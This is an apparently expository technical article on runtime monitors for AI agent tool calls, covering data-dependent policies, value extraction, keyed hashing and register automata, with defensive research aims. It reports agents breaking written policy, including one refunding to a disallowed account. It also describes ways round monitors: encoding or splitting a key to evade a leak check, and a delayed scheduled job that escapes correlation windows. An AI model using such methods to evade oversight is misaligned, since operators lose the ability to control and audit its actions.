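# Runtime monitoring of data-dependent policies for AI agent actions

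## Policies about values, and what a monitor does

Runtime monitoring checks a program's behaviour against a rule while the program runs, or afterwards from a record of the run. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that look up a record, send a message or move money. The model chooses each call and its arguments during the run, and it may take different steps on two runs of the same task. Some rules concern only the kind of call, such as a ban on deleting files, but many others concern the values inside the calls. For example, a rule may require a refund to go back to the account that paid. Whether a refund complies then depends on an account number from an earlier call, perhaps dozens of steps before. A program that checks this rule has to extract that number, store it and compare it with the one in the refund call.

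### A customer-service agent

Take the customer-service agent of an online shop. Its tools authenticate a customer, read orders, charge and refund payments, read the credentials for partner sites, transfer money and send messages. One session might leave this record:

| | Event type | Data values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | authenticate | customer c204 |
| 2 | read_order | order W7731, owner c204 |
| 3 | payment | order W7731, account card-5512, transaction T901 |
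| 4 | read_credential | key-4f9a |
| 5 | transfer | recipient courier-18, €120, 5 October |
| 6 | refund | transaction T901, order W7731, account card-5512 |
| 7 | send_message | to mia@example.com, "W7731 cancelled" |

The customer pays for an order and changes her mind. The agent reads the key to the courier's booking site, pays the courier to fetch the parcel, refunds the card and writes to the customer.

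Each row is an event, which is one recorded step with a type and some data values. The events in order make up the trace. The values can come from a tool call's arguments or its result. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a rule language for agent traces, record each step as a tool name, arguments, a result and a position in the trace. In row 2, the order number is an argument and the owner comes from the result.

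This agent has a fixed set of seven event types, but the number of possible data values is unlimited because the shop keeps issuing new order and transaction numbers. In *Monitorability for the Modal Mu-Calculus over Systems with Data*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2025) model such data as values from an infinite set that can only be compared for equality. They distinguish a system's control flow (which signals it emits, and when) from its data flow (what information it handles). A data-dependent policy is a rule about data flow, and its verdict depends on how the values in different events compare.

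### Five policies

The agent must follow five such policies. The short traces below omit values irrelevant to the policy, and both transfers in the last row happen on the same day.

| Policy | Rule | Complies | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| same-customer | After the agent authenticates a customer, it may read only that customer's records. | authenticate(c204), read_order(W7731, c204) | authenticate(c204), read_order(W8802, c311) |
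| secret-leak | No credential the agent has read may appear in a later outgoing message. | read_credential(key-4f9a), send_message("W7731 cancelled") | read_credential(key-4f9a), send_message("use key-4f9a") |
| single-refund | The agent may not refund any transaction twice. | refund(T901), refund(T902) | refund(T901), refund(T901) |
| refund-account | A refund for an order may go only to an account that earlier paid for that order. | payment(W7731, card-5512), refund(W7731, card-5512) | payment(W7731, card-5512), refund(W7731, paypal-9497) |
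| recipient-cap | The total the agent sends to any one recipient in a day may not exceed €500. | transfer(courier-18, €300), transfer(courier-25, €250) | transfer(courier-18, €300), transfer(courier-18, €250) |

The seven-event session complies with all five.

The policies differ in what a checker must remember. For same-customer, it needs only one customer number. For refund-account, it must remember which card paid for which order. If card-5512 paid for W7731 and card-9040 paid for W8802, a refund for W7731 to card-9040 is a violation, even though both the order and the card have appeared before. Recipient-cap requires arithmetic as well as equality checks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary past-time temporal logic (a notation for rules about what happened earlier) cannot add numbers, so limits on a quantity over a time window need a more expressive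 language.

Three of the five policies are close to existing written rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents using simulated shoppers and a written retail policy. Under that policy, the agent may help only one user per conversation, may return or exchange a delivered order only once, and must send a refund to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The refund-account policy above omits the gift-card exception.

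Agents do break these rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench customer who insists on a PayPal refund for an order she paid for by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models available at the time, tried to send the refund to PayPal even though its standing instructions contained the rule. We can't estimate a failure rate from one transcript, but it shows that writing a rule into the prompt does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

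The checker that Kamath and colleagues built handles this case by querying the shop's database for the original payment method, because the agent's tool calls may never have included it. A monitor that has only the trace can't do this, so if card-5512 paid last month and the trace begins today, a proper refund looks like a violation. *Runtime Monitoring*, an engineering guideline from the Austrian Institute of Technology, states the general condition that the observable interface must contain every signal the requirements refer to. For the same reason, single-refund and recipient-cap need a trace that combines every session in which the agent could refund the transaction or pay the recipient.

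### Same calls, different verdicts

The simplest control on an agent is a list of the tools it may use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, treats a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step, and a state that several agents share. A tool list uses only the identity and the type of the proposed step. It does not help against any of the five violations in the shop example, because the shop's agent needs every one of its tools to do its job.

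Rules over event types can do better than a tool list because they can take the sequence of events into account, as in "no read_order before authenticate". In another case from Kamath and colleagues, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera. The agent, running under a guardrail system called DynaGuard, looked up her order and disclosed its details without authenticating her first. The example rule would have caught that, but it would not catch a caller who authenticates as herself and then asks about a stranger's order. The rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote therefore also requires the user ID returned by the authentication call to equal the ID of the order's owner.

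No rule over event types can replace that clause. Such a rule depends only on the sequence of types that remains when the data values are removed from a trace, so it gives the same verdict on any two traces that share that sequence. In every row of the policy table, the complying trace and the violating trace have the same types in the same order, so no rule over event types is equivalent to any of the five policies. In the full session, changing only the value card-5512 in event 6 to paypal-9497 also turns a compliant session into a violation.

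Values can be encoded in the types only when all the transactions are known in advance. With ten known transactions, there could be one type for "refund of T901", another for "refund of T902", and so on. But somebody has to write the rule before the shop issues next week's transaction numbers, and no finite list of types covers them all.

A rule over types can err on the safe side. "No refund after a refund" catches every double refund, but it also blocks the second refund for every customer who returns two things. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this kind of caution on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. For example, in two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In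 the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the transaction lookup had returned, while in the attacked run it goes to an account number that occurs only in the text of a planted email.

Kekatos and colleagues compared two rules on GPT-4o's banking runs. The type rule flags every money transfer, since the recorded runs contain no approvals that could excuse one. The value rule flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent looked up earlier.

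| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type only | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payee value | 70.0% | 24.0% |

Checking the payee nearly halved the false alarms but lowered detection by about nine points. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. In the 700 harmless banking runs across all the models in the benchmark, the value rule cleared 75 runs that the type rule had flagged. This larger sample confirms that the reduction in false alarms is real. The value rule can only flag runs that the type rule also flags, so the fact that it flagged no additional runs is not evidence in its favour. The remaining false alarms are legitimate transfers to payees that no earlier lookup had returned, and no comparison with past payees can clear them.

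Kekatos and colleagues grant that ordinary code that stores past payees could make the same check. They argue that a policy written in a formal, declarative language is easier to audit and reuse than one embedded in the code of a single application.

### Checking one execution

Runtime verification is the field that studies such checkers. A runtime verifier observes one execution of a system and compares it with a specification. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues apply the method to any system with observable behaviour, including hardware and sensor networks. The method needs no model of the system's internals. Aceto and colleagues mention closed-source code as a case where no such model is available, and much the same is true of an agent built on a commercial language model.

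However, the result covers only the observed execution. If the seven-event session complies, the agent kept to its policies in that session, but the trace does not show whether it would have done so with a more insistent customer. AIT warns that analyzing individual traces cannot by itself establish that a system is correct. Static verification, which proves something about all possible runs before any of them happens, would give that assurance, but *SoK* judges it impractical at present for whole pipelines that contain a large language model, and treats runtime verification as a complement to it.

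Checking the trace catches violations that checking the outcome misses. τ-bench scores an agent by the final state of the shop's database and the information in its replies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it returns an order without asking the customer to confirm, which violates the written policy. A violation of the same-customer policy is even harder to find afterwards, because reading another customer's order leaves the database unchanged.

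### Verdicts and prefixes

A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and may issue a verdict that the trace violates the policy or that it satisfies it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) requires the monitor to base its verdict on a finite part of the trace and never to change it, whatever events follow. An operator who has frozen an account because of a reported violation needs to know that the monitor will not later withdraw the report.

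A monitor's verdict is final, so the monitor can issue one only when no later event could change it. Let *P* be the set of traces that comply with a policy. A finite trace *s* is a bad prefix if no trace that begins with *s* is in *P*, and a good prefix if every trace that begins with *s* is in *P*. The two events authenticate(c204), read_order(W8802, c311) form a bad prefix for the same-customer policy, because no later event can undo the read.

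A policy is a safety policy if every violating trace has a bad prefix, so that each violation becomes certain at a specific event. All five of the shop's policies are safety policies, and none has a good prefix, because the agent may still refund T901 a second time or mail out a key even if the session has been correct so far. A monitor for these policies can therefore report violations but never satisfaction. While it reports nothing, we can conclude only that it has found no violation so far.

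Two further terms describe how far to trust a monitor. It is sound if every verdict it issues is correct. It is complete for violations if every violating trace eventually gets a verdict, and complete for satisfactions if every satisfying trace does. The single-refund policy shows how these can come apart:

- A monitor that never reports anything is sound, and worthless.
- A monitor that reports a violation at any second refund misses no double refund, but it is unsound, because it condemns the harmless pair T901, T902.
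- A monitor that keeps only the latest refunded transaction and compares each new refund with it reports nothing but real repeats, so it is sound. It misses the sequence T901, T902, T901, so it is incomplete.
- A monitor that keeps every refunded transaction number is sound and complete for violations. Its memory grows for as long as the agent keeps refunding new transactions.

Whether a fixed number of memory cells, as in a register automaton, could replace that growing store is a harder question than it looks.

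A monitor can read events online, while the agent works, or in a replay of a stored log. Both methods give the same verdicts on the same events. An online monitor that sees a call before the tool executes it can act as a gate and refuse the call, but a replay can only find violations that have already happened. Kaptein and colleagues observe that an organisation is limited to replay when it uses an outside company's agent that supplies logs but offers no way to intercept calls.

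One advantage of replay is that the log has an end. Suppose the shop also required a confirmation message after every refund. While the agent is still running, a monitor can't be certain that this rule has been violated, because the message may still come. Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules both online and on finished traces, but they evaluate rules of this kind only after the run ends.

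## Turning agent activity into events with comparable values

The seven events in the shop's session are already tidy. An agent's real output is text, and the model might propose the refund in event 6 like this:

`refund({"txn": "t901", "order": "#W7731", "to": "card-5512", "note": "c204 cancelled"})`

The earlier payment event lists the transaction as T901 and the order as W7731. A monitor that compared exact strings would find no payment for order #W7731 and would falsely report a violation. Other software therefore has to turn each call into a typed event, with values in the same format as those in earlier events, before the monitor runs.

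### From a tool call to an event

The developer first intercepts the agent's tool calls by wrapping each tool in a function that passes a copy of the call to the monitor and then runs the tool. If the wrapper waits for the monitor's verdict before running the tool, the monitor can block the call.

Next, a parser turns the argument text into named fields, so that "txn" becomes the transaction. Some values, such as the owner of the order in event 2, arrive only with the result, so the parser has to match each result to its call, even when the agent runs several tools at once. If the parser can't read a call, it should report the failure, because otherwise the monitor could leave a refund out of its count.

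Free text has no fields, so the extractor has to find the values in a message such as "W7731 cancelled, money back to card-5512". Patterns work for values with a fixed format, such as order numbers. For names and other personal data, developers often use Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft that combines patterns with a trained language-processing model. It returns the type of each item, its start and end in the text, and a confidence score.

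Zheng and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, build on Presidio to check an agent against a privacy policy. Their tool reads the HTTP traffic between the agent, its tools and the language model. To each piece of personal data it adds four notes:

- whether the user supplied it directly or it came through another service
- whether the task needs it
- which outside party received it
- how long ago the agent collected it

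In Zheng and Hu's example, an agent searches the web for a friend's contact details, and the tool flags the search request because it contains the friend's personal email address. They prove that if the annotated data passes the check, the agent has complied with the policy. The proof assumes that the tool detects all the sensitive data the policy covers, which is the hard part in practice.

Normalisation then gives each value one standard form. For the shop, it removes the "#" from order numbers and puts transaction numbers in capitals. The right rules depend on the field, because ignoring case is harmless for the shop's transaction numbers but could make two different credentials match. The event should also record each value's type, so that an order numbered 5512 never matches a card ending in 5512.

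The last step is to record the event with its values, its position in the trace, and the outcome of the call. Suppose the payment service rejects the refund of T901 because of a network fault and the agent tries again. If the failed attempt is recorded as a refund, the single-refund monitor reports a violation on the second try, although the customer has received her money only once.

### Tool interface or operating system

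A wrapper around the tools captures only what passes through them. This is enough for the shop's agent, which has seven narrow tools. A coding agent, however, usually has a tool that runs any shell command, and a command can do far more than its text shows. For example, `curl -d @courier.key` followed by a web address sends the contents of a key file to that address. The tool call contains the file's name but not the key, so a secret-leak monitor at the tool interface has no key value to compare.

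The alternative is to record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. These calls would show a process opening courier.key and then connecting to an outside address. But they are a poor source of business values. The shop's refund leaves the machine as encrypted bytes written to a network connection, so a monitor cannot read the order number or account.

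Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine the two. Their tool reads the agent's traffic with the model inside the encryption library, where it is still plain text, and records system calls in the Linux kernel. It then links a model response to later system calls using three clues:

- whether the agent's process started the process that made the call
- whether the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
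- whether a filename, address or command from the response appears in the call

On three coding tasks, each run three times, the recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

These clues fail when the effect comes later or from another process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to install an hourly job. An hour later, the computer's scheduler runs the job and opens a connection to the attacker.

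| Capture point | Records | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | The user's request and the installation of the job | The later run and the connection |
| System calls | The job file, the later run and the connection | The request that led to them |
| AgentSight's combination | The request and the installation | The later run, because the scheduler is not a descendant of the agent and the delay exceeds the window |

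System calls also leave the flow of data uncertain. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) infers actions such as "copy" and "upload" from system calls and a network proxy. It assumes that whatever a process writes may come from any file the process has read, which causes some false alarms.

For the shop's five policies, the tool interface is the better capture point as long as the agent has no shell. If the agent has a shell, system-level capture is also needed, at least for the secret-leak policy.

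### What equality needs

Even in a complete record, one thing appearing under two names can cause a false alarm or a missed violation, depending on the policy. Same-customer and refund-account require a value to match an earlier one, so if the monitor overlooks a match, it reports a violation that did not happen. Single-refund and secret-leak forbid a match, so an overlooked match hides a real violation. Recipient-cap can also miss a violation, because a recipient with two names gets two separate totals. If the monitor instead treats two different things as equal, it can miss violations of same-customer and refund-account and raise false alarms for the other three policies.

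| What happens | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds T901, then t901, which is the same transaction | single-refund | Missed violation |
| A card pays for W7731, and the agent refunds it for #W7731 | refund-account | False alarm |
| The payment shows the full card number, the refund only "card ending 5512" | refund-account | False alarm |
| The monitor compares only the last four digits, and the refund goes to another card ending in 5512 | refund-account | Missed violation |
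| The agent reads key-4f9a and sends a2V5LTRmOWE=, the same key in Base64 encoding | secret-leak | Missed violation |
| The agent sends "key-4" in one message and "f9a" in the next | secret-leak | Missed violation |
| The customer authenticates as mia@example.com, and the order belongs to c204 | same-customer | False alarm |
| The agent sends €300 to courier-18 and €300 to the same courier's bank account number | recipient-cap | Missed violation |

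Different formats are the easiest problem to solve, because they only need a rule for each field. A formatting rule cannot match an email address to a customer number, so the extractor has to look both up in the customer database and replace them with c204. This lookup can go wrong if a couple shares one email address but has two accounts. It might return the wrong account, or it might merge the two, which would make the monitor miss a read of the partner's order.

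When card numbers are masked, the event contains only the last four digits. There are 10,000 possible endings, so a shop with a million cards on file has about a hundred cards with each ending. Refund-account compares a refund only with the cards that paid for the same order, which makes an accidental match unlikely, about 1 in 10,000 for a randomly chosen wrong card. A better solution is for the payment service to return a token, a stand-in that is always the same for the same card.

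No normalisation rule solves the credential problem completely. The extractor can decode Base64 and other common encodings, and join consecutive messages to the same recipient before searching them. But a language model can spell a key backwards or write its digits as words, and no finite list of decoders covers every way it could disguise a key. A secret-leak monitor that compares values can therefore catch careless leaks, but a determined attacker can get around it.

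### Comparing secrets without storing them

To enforce secret-leak and refund-account, a monitor has to keep track of keys and card numbers, which someone could then steal from its memory. But the monitor only has to check whether a new value equals an earlier one, which doesn't require knowing the values themselves.

A hash function turns a value of any length into a short tag. The same value always gives the same tag, and there is no practical way to compute the value from the tag. But an attacker who has the tag can hash every possible value until one gives the same tag. This is feasible for card numbers but not for long random keys, which have far too many possibilities.

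A typical card number has 16 digits. The first six or eight identify the issuing bank, and one digit is a checksum, so only a tenth of digit strings are valid. That leaves 10⁹ valid numbers for a known six-digit prefix. An attacker who also has a shortened version of the number, from a receipt or a log, has far fewer to search. The card-industry limits reproduced in SecureTrust's *Migration to eight digit bank identification numbers* let a company keep the first six digits and four others, or the first eight and four others if the bank's prefix has eight digits. With the checksum, that leaves 100,000 possibilities in the first case and 1,000 in the second. CyberCX, a security consultancy, estimates that a 64-core computer can recover about 1,000 card numbers a second from plain hashes paired with shortened numbers. At that rate, ten million cards take about three hours.

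A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The most common one is HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), and the monitor uses it as follows:

1. When card-5512 pays for W7731, the extractor normalises the full card number and computes tag = HMAC(*k*, number), where *k* is the secret key.
2. The monitor stores the order number with the tag and discards the card number.
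3. When the agent proposes a refund for W7731, the extractor computes the tag of the new account with the same *k*, and the monitor compares the two tags.

A thief can't test guesses against the tags without *k*, but one who takes both can go through the card numbers as before, so the shop has to keep *k* on a separate system. If the shop changes *k* in the middle of a trace, it also has to recompute the stored tags. Otherwise, old and new tags for the same card would differ, and every proper refund of an earlier payment would look like a violation.

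Hashing makes normalisation more important, because one stray space changes the whole tag and the monitor can no longer compare the originals to detect that two values are nearly the same. A masked number can't be compared with the tag of a full one. Hashing also makes it harder to search inside text. To find a 40-character key in a 2,000-character message, the extractor has to hash every stretch of 40 characters, which takes 1,961 hashes. It also needs the lengths of the keys it is looking for.

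The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires companies to make full card numbers unreadable wherever they store them, including in audit logs. This covers any agent trace that contains card numbers. The standard permits four methods: hashing, truncation (permanently deleting some of the digits), tokens and strong encryption. Since 31 March 2025, hashes must be keyed and cover the entire number, and the company must manage the keys under the standard's rules. The Council's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed PANs* (2023) explains that the keyed-hash requirement does not apply to numbers hashed before that date. Older logs may therefore still contain plain hashes, which an attacker can reverse and which won't match any newer tag.

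The standard also warns that anyone with both the hashed and truncated versions of a number can easily reconstruct it, and accepts keyed hashing as one way to prevent this. So a monitor could store the last four digits with the keyed tag and compare them with masked numbers.

The shop's payment system could compute the tags and send only those to the monitor. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How can hashing be used to protect Primary Account Numbers (PAN)*, the system that does the hashing has to meet the standard, but hashes stored in a separate environment no longer count as card data.

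Tags can also be too short. A tag of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so two different inputs get the same tag with probability 1/2ᵇ. Among *n* different values there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the expected number of colliding pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 divided by 2ᵇ. One million values form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs:

| Tag length | Possible tags | Expected colliding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 116 |
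| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 0.00000003, or 3 in 100 million |

If the shop refunded a million transactions once each and stored 32-bit tags, the single-refund monitor would raise about 116 false alarms. With 64-bit tags, it would almost certainly raise none.

### C-Trace

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) measures how much extraction errors degrade a monitor's performance. Its system, C-Trace, checks agents against four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. C-Trace intercepts every message and tool call and records six kinds of event: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent and erasure. It labels each event with the categories of personal data involved, such as email or date of birth, and the purposes the event serves, such as support or marketing. A policy file lists the permitted purposes,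 the data each one needs and the purpose of each tool.

| Principle | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Using personal data for a purpose requires an earlier consent event for that purpose, unless the policy exempts it as a legitimate interest. | A marketing email to a customer who never opted in |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose of an event must be on the policy's list. | Exporting an address to an analytics service |
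| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs. | A date of birth in an order lookup |
| Erasure | After an erasure event for a person, no later event may disclose that person's identifier. | Reading back a deleted customer's email address |

Only the erasure rule compares values from an unlimited set. Purposes and data categories come from short lists the company writes in advance, so rules over event types could express the other three rules if each type included its purposes and categories. The consent rule checks the purpose of the consent but not who gave it, which is safe only if each trace belongs to one person.

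C-Trace records a consent event only when the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, reports one. In one test dialogue, a user claims to have agreed to marketing the day before. C-Trace treats the claim as an ordinary user message and blocks the marketing email. The shop's authenticate event must likewise come from the result of the authentication tool, because otherwise anyone could authenticate as c204 by typing that ID. C-Trace does accept a clear deletion request from the user as an erasure event. A false erasure event is less risky than a false consent event because it only adds restrictions instead of permitting more actions.

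C-Trace either forwards an event, blocks it, or removes the offending data and checks it again. It keeps an accepted trace, which leaves out blocked events and is the only one used for later checks, and an audit trace, which records every event and the verdicts for a human reviewer. The shop needs this separation as well. Suppose the agent proposes to refund T901 to the wrong account, the monitor blocks the call, and the agent then corrects the account. If the blocked call stayed in the trace that the monitor checks, the corrected call would count as a second refund of T901.

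Kahani and colleagues tested the system on four agents, for retail, air travel, healthcare and bank onboarding. They ran the agents on gpt-4o-mini and configured them never to refuse a request, so that the results would reflect the monitor alone. Without a monitor, the agents committed the intended violation in 1,033 of 1,600 attack dialogues. Presidio, filtering each event separately, stopped much of the excessive data collection but almost none of the consent violations. Against the retail agent, 98% of the consent attacks still succeeded.

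With perfect extraction, C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarm in 400 harmless dialogues. These results are limited evidence of its accuracy, because the program that decides whether an attack succeeded reads the same events and policy file as the monitor. Kahani and colleagues say that perfect detection follows by construction. They also had a language model judge 251 of the violations from the text of the law. It agreed in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of the consent cases, where the law leaves more room for interpretation.

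The tests with imperfect extraction are more informative. The researchers hid each data category from the monitor with a fixed probability and counted how many real violations the monitor missed. Separately, they added wrong categories to harmless dialogues and counted the false alarms. The ranges cover the four agents.

| Error rate | Consent missed | Purpose missed | Minimisation missed | Erasure missed | False alarms |
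|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The purpose rule is unaffected because the test did not disturb purposes, which come from the policy file and the request. For the other three rules, the monitor is about as reliable as its extractor. Speed also depends mainly on the extractor. Checking the rules takes a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, whereas Zheng and Hu give Presidio's average time as less than 100 milliseconds for a text of moderate length.

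The team wrote the policy in Python for the live monitor, in Rego (a language for access rules) for auditors, and in MFOTL (a temporal logic for rules about values and time). The Python and MFOTL versions gave the same verdicts on all 400 traces in one comparison, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720 in another. This is good evidence that the three versions express the same policy, but it doesn't show that the events are right, because every version reads the same annotations and would repeat the same extraction error.

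These tests did not include several of the failures described above. The errors were random, while an attacker can choose an encoding that the extractor misses every time. The noise also affected categories and not identifiers, so the results don't show what happens when a customer erases her data under her email address and the agent later discloses her customer number. Kahani and colleagues name further gaps, including text in unexpected languages and values that the extractor cuts off in the wrong place. The attack prompts, some generated by a program and others opening with text from public collections, stayed fixed, so no attacker adapted to the monitor's refusals. The erasure rule was also tested less thoroughly than the number of dialogues suggests. In one of its two sets of attack prompts, the unmonitored agents disclosed erased data in only 9 of 200 dialogues, so the monitor had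 very few disclosures to prevent.

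## Register automata: monitors with a fixed number of memory cells

To check the same-customer policy, a monitor has to store one customer number and compare it with the owner of every order the agent reads. An ordinary finite-state machine can only record the number in its state, so it would need a separate state for each customer, and the shop keeps gaining customers. *Finite-Memory Automata* (Kaminski and Francez, 1994) introduced a machine that adds a fixed number of memory cells, called registers, to the finite set of states. Most later work calls it a register automaton.

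A register automaton can copy an input value into a register and compare a register with a new input, but it cannot compute anything from either (Kaminski and Tan, 2006, *Regular Expressions for Languages over Infinite Alphabets*). For example, it can't add two amounts or look at the first digit of a card number. Registers add power only when the supply of values is unlimited. According to *The Learnability of Simple Deterministic Finite-Memory Automata*, these machines, on a finite set of values, accept exactly what ordinary finite-state machines accept.

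### States, registers, guards and updates

A register automaton used as a monitor has a finite set of states, including a start state and a violation state, and *m* registers, which may begin empty. Its transitions lead from one state to another. Each transition applies to one event type and has two further parts:

- The guard is a condition on the values in the event. It can require a value to equal the content of a register, or to differ from it, and it can combine several such tests with "and".
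- The update copies values from the event into registers, or leaves the registers alone.

*Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) gives a notation for events with several values. If the event carries (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) and the registers hold (*u*₁, …, *u*ₘ), the guard "eq *i j*" is true when *u*ᵢ = *v*ⱼ, and "neq *i j*" is true when *u*ᵢ ≠ *v*ⱼ. The update "set *i* := *j*" replaces *u*ᵢ with *v*ⱼ.

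A configuration consists of the current state and the contents of the registers, which together are everything the automaton has kept from the trace so far. There are finitely many states but infinitely many configurations, because a register can hold any of infinitely many values. For each event, the automaton reaches its next configuration by taking a transition that leaves the current state and whose guard holds. No transition leaves the violation state, because a monitor's verdicts must be final.

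### The same-customer automaton

The same-customer policy needs one register, *r*, and three states. In the table, *c* is the customer in an authenticate event, and *w* and *o* are the order and its owner in a read_order event. An event that matches no row leaves the configuration unchanged.

| State | Event | Guard | Update | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | authenticate(*c*) | none | *r* := *c* | serving |
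| serving | read_order(*w*, *o*) | *o* = *r* | none | serving |
| serving | read_order(*w*, *o*) | *o* ≠ *r* | none | violation |
| serving | authenticate(*c*) | none | *r* := *c* | serving |

Here is a run in which the agent first helps customer c204 properly and then reads a stranger's order:

| Event | State afterwards | Register *r* |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | waiting | empty |
| authenticate(c204) | serving | c204 |
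| read_order(W7731, c204) | serving | c204 |
| payment(W7731, card-5512) | serving | c204 |
| read_order(W8802, c311) | violation | c204 |
| read_order(W7731, c204) | violation | c204 |

The fourth event completes a bad prefix, and the harmless read that follows changes nothing.

The policy restricts reads only after authentication, so this automaton permits a read in the waiting state. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint on which policies a gate can enforce on tool-using agents, gives a one-register automaton for a stricter rule that also forbids access before authentication. The shop's automaton needs one more row to enforce the stricter rule, going from waiting to violation on any read_order event.

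### Re-authentication and interleaved sessions

The last row of the transition table settles a question that the policy leaves open. Suppose c204 authenticates, and then c311 authenticates in the same conversation. On a literal reading, the agent may now read only c204's records and also only c311's records, so it may read nothing. The shop probably means something else, and each candidate needs a different automaton:

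| Intended rule | Change to the automaton | Agent then reads c204's order | Agent then reads c311's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest customer counts | None | Violation | Allowed |
| The first customer counts | Delete the last row | Allowed | Violation |
| One customer per conversation | Go to violation if *c* ≠ *r* | Violation already reported | Violation already reported |
| Both customers count | Add a second register | Allowed | Allowed |

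τ-bench's retail policy, with its limit of one user per conversation, corresponds to the third row. The last option is the only one that costs memory, and a third customer would need a third register.

A log that mixes two conversations causes worse errors. Say c204 authenticates in conversation A, and c311 authenticates in conversation B a moment later. The single register now holds c311. If the agent in conversation A reads c204's order, the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. If that agent reads c311's order instead, the monitor finds a match and misses a real violation.

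The remedy is to put a conversation number in every event and store it with the customer number. Each conversation then needs two registers, so monitoring two at once takes four. A busy shop has no fixed limit on open conversations, so in practice a developer would run a separate copy of the automaton for each conversation.

### Why renaming does not change the verdict

A register automaton gives the same verdict on a trace after the trace's values are replaced consistently, as long as different values stay different. For example, every c204 could become c900 and every W7731 could become W0001.

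To see why, let π be the renaming function. It is one-to-one, meaning it never sends two different values to the same new value. Suppose the automaton has reached the same state on both traces, and wherever a register holds *u* on the original trace, it holds π(*u*) on the renamed one. This is true at the start, when the registers are empty. When the next event arrives, a guard compares some *u* with some *v* on the original trace, and π(*u*) with π(*v*) on the renamed one. These comparisons have the same result because π is one-to-one, so the automaton can take the same transition on both traces. The update then copies *v* on the original trace and π(*v*) on the renamed one, so the states and registers still correspond. This holds after every event, so the two runs end in the same state.

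To enforce a rule that names a particular value, such as a ban on transfers to one blacklisted account, the developer stores that value in a register before the run begins. Kaminski and Tan handle such constants the same way. The argument still holds for these rules as long as the renaming leaves the constants unchanged.

Because of this invariance, the shop can replace card numbers with tags from a keyed hash and still get the same verdicts from a register automaton, provided the developer also hashes any constants. The hash is a renaming unless two card numbers receive the same tag, which is rare.

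Because of the same invariance, register automata cannot express many ordinary policies. Each row below shows a trace that complies with a rule and a renaming of that trace that violates the rule.

| Rule | Complies | Violates |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix: refund only cards whose number starts with 4 | refund(4539…) | refund(5412…) |
| Amount: no refund above €500 | refund(€300) | refund(€700) |
| Date: refund within 30 days of payment | payment(1 September), refund(20 September) | payment(1 September), refund(20 November) |
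| Order: invoice numbers must increase | invoice(17), invoice(18) | invoice(18), invoice(17) |

An automaton that only compares the values in a trace with one another gets one trace in every row wrong.

The extractor can make up for some of this. It can test the amount and report "large_refund" or "small_refund" as the event type, and it can do the same with a card prefix. Ray's model supports this by letting guards use a fixed list of yes-or-no answers from outside the automaton. The date rule is harder because the extractor would have to store when the customer paid, which is the monitor's job. Secret-leak also depends on the extractor because the automaton can compare a register only with a whole value, not with part of a message.

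### Time and memory

An automaton with *m* registers needs at most *m* × *n* equality tests to evaluate every guard for an event with *n* values, and it then overwrites at most *m* registers. The same-customer automaton makes one comparison for each order the agent reads.

The automaton needs 66 bits of memory, two to record which of its three states it is in and 64 to store the customer number as a tag. This total stays the same no matter how many events it processes, as long as the automaton is deterministic, with exactly one possible next configuration for each event, and the values have a limited length.

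A deterministic register automaton has a fixed number of registers, so one that monitors single-refund must discard earlier transactions once the agent has refunded more than the registers can hold. Tzevelekos's *Fresh-Register Automata* extends the model to recognise when a value has not appeared earlier in the run, which is the test that single-refund requires.

### Adding up amounts

Recipient-cap fails for a different reason. Under the shop's €500 limit, transfers of €300 and €250 to courier-18 on one day are a violation, but transfers of €300 and €150 are not. Renaming €250 to €150 turns one trace into the other, so equality tests cannot distinguish them.

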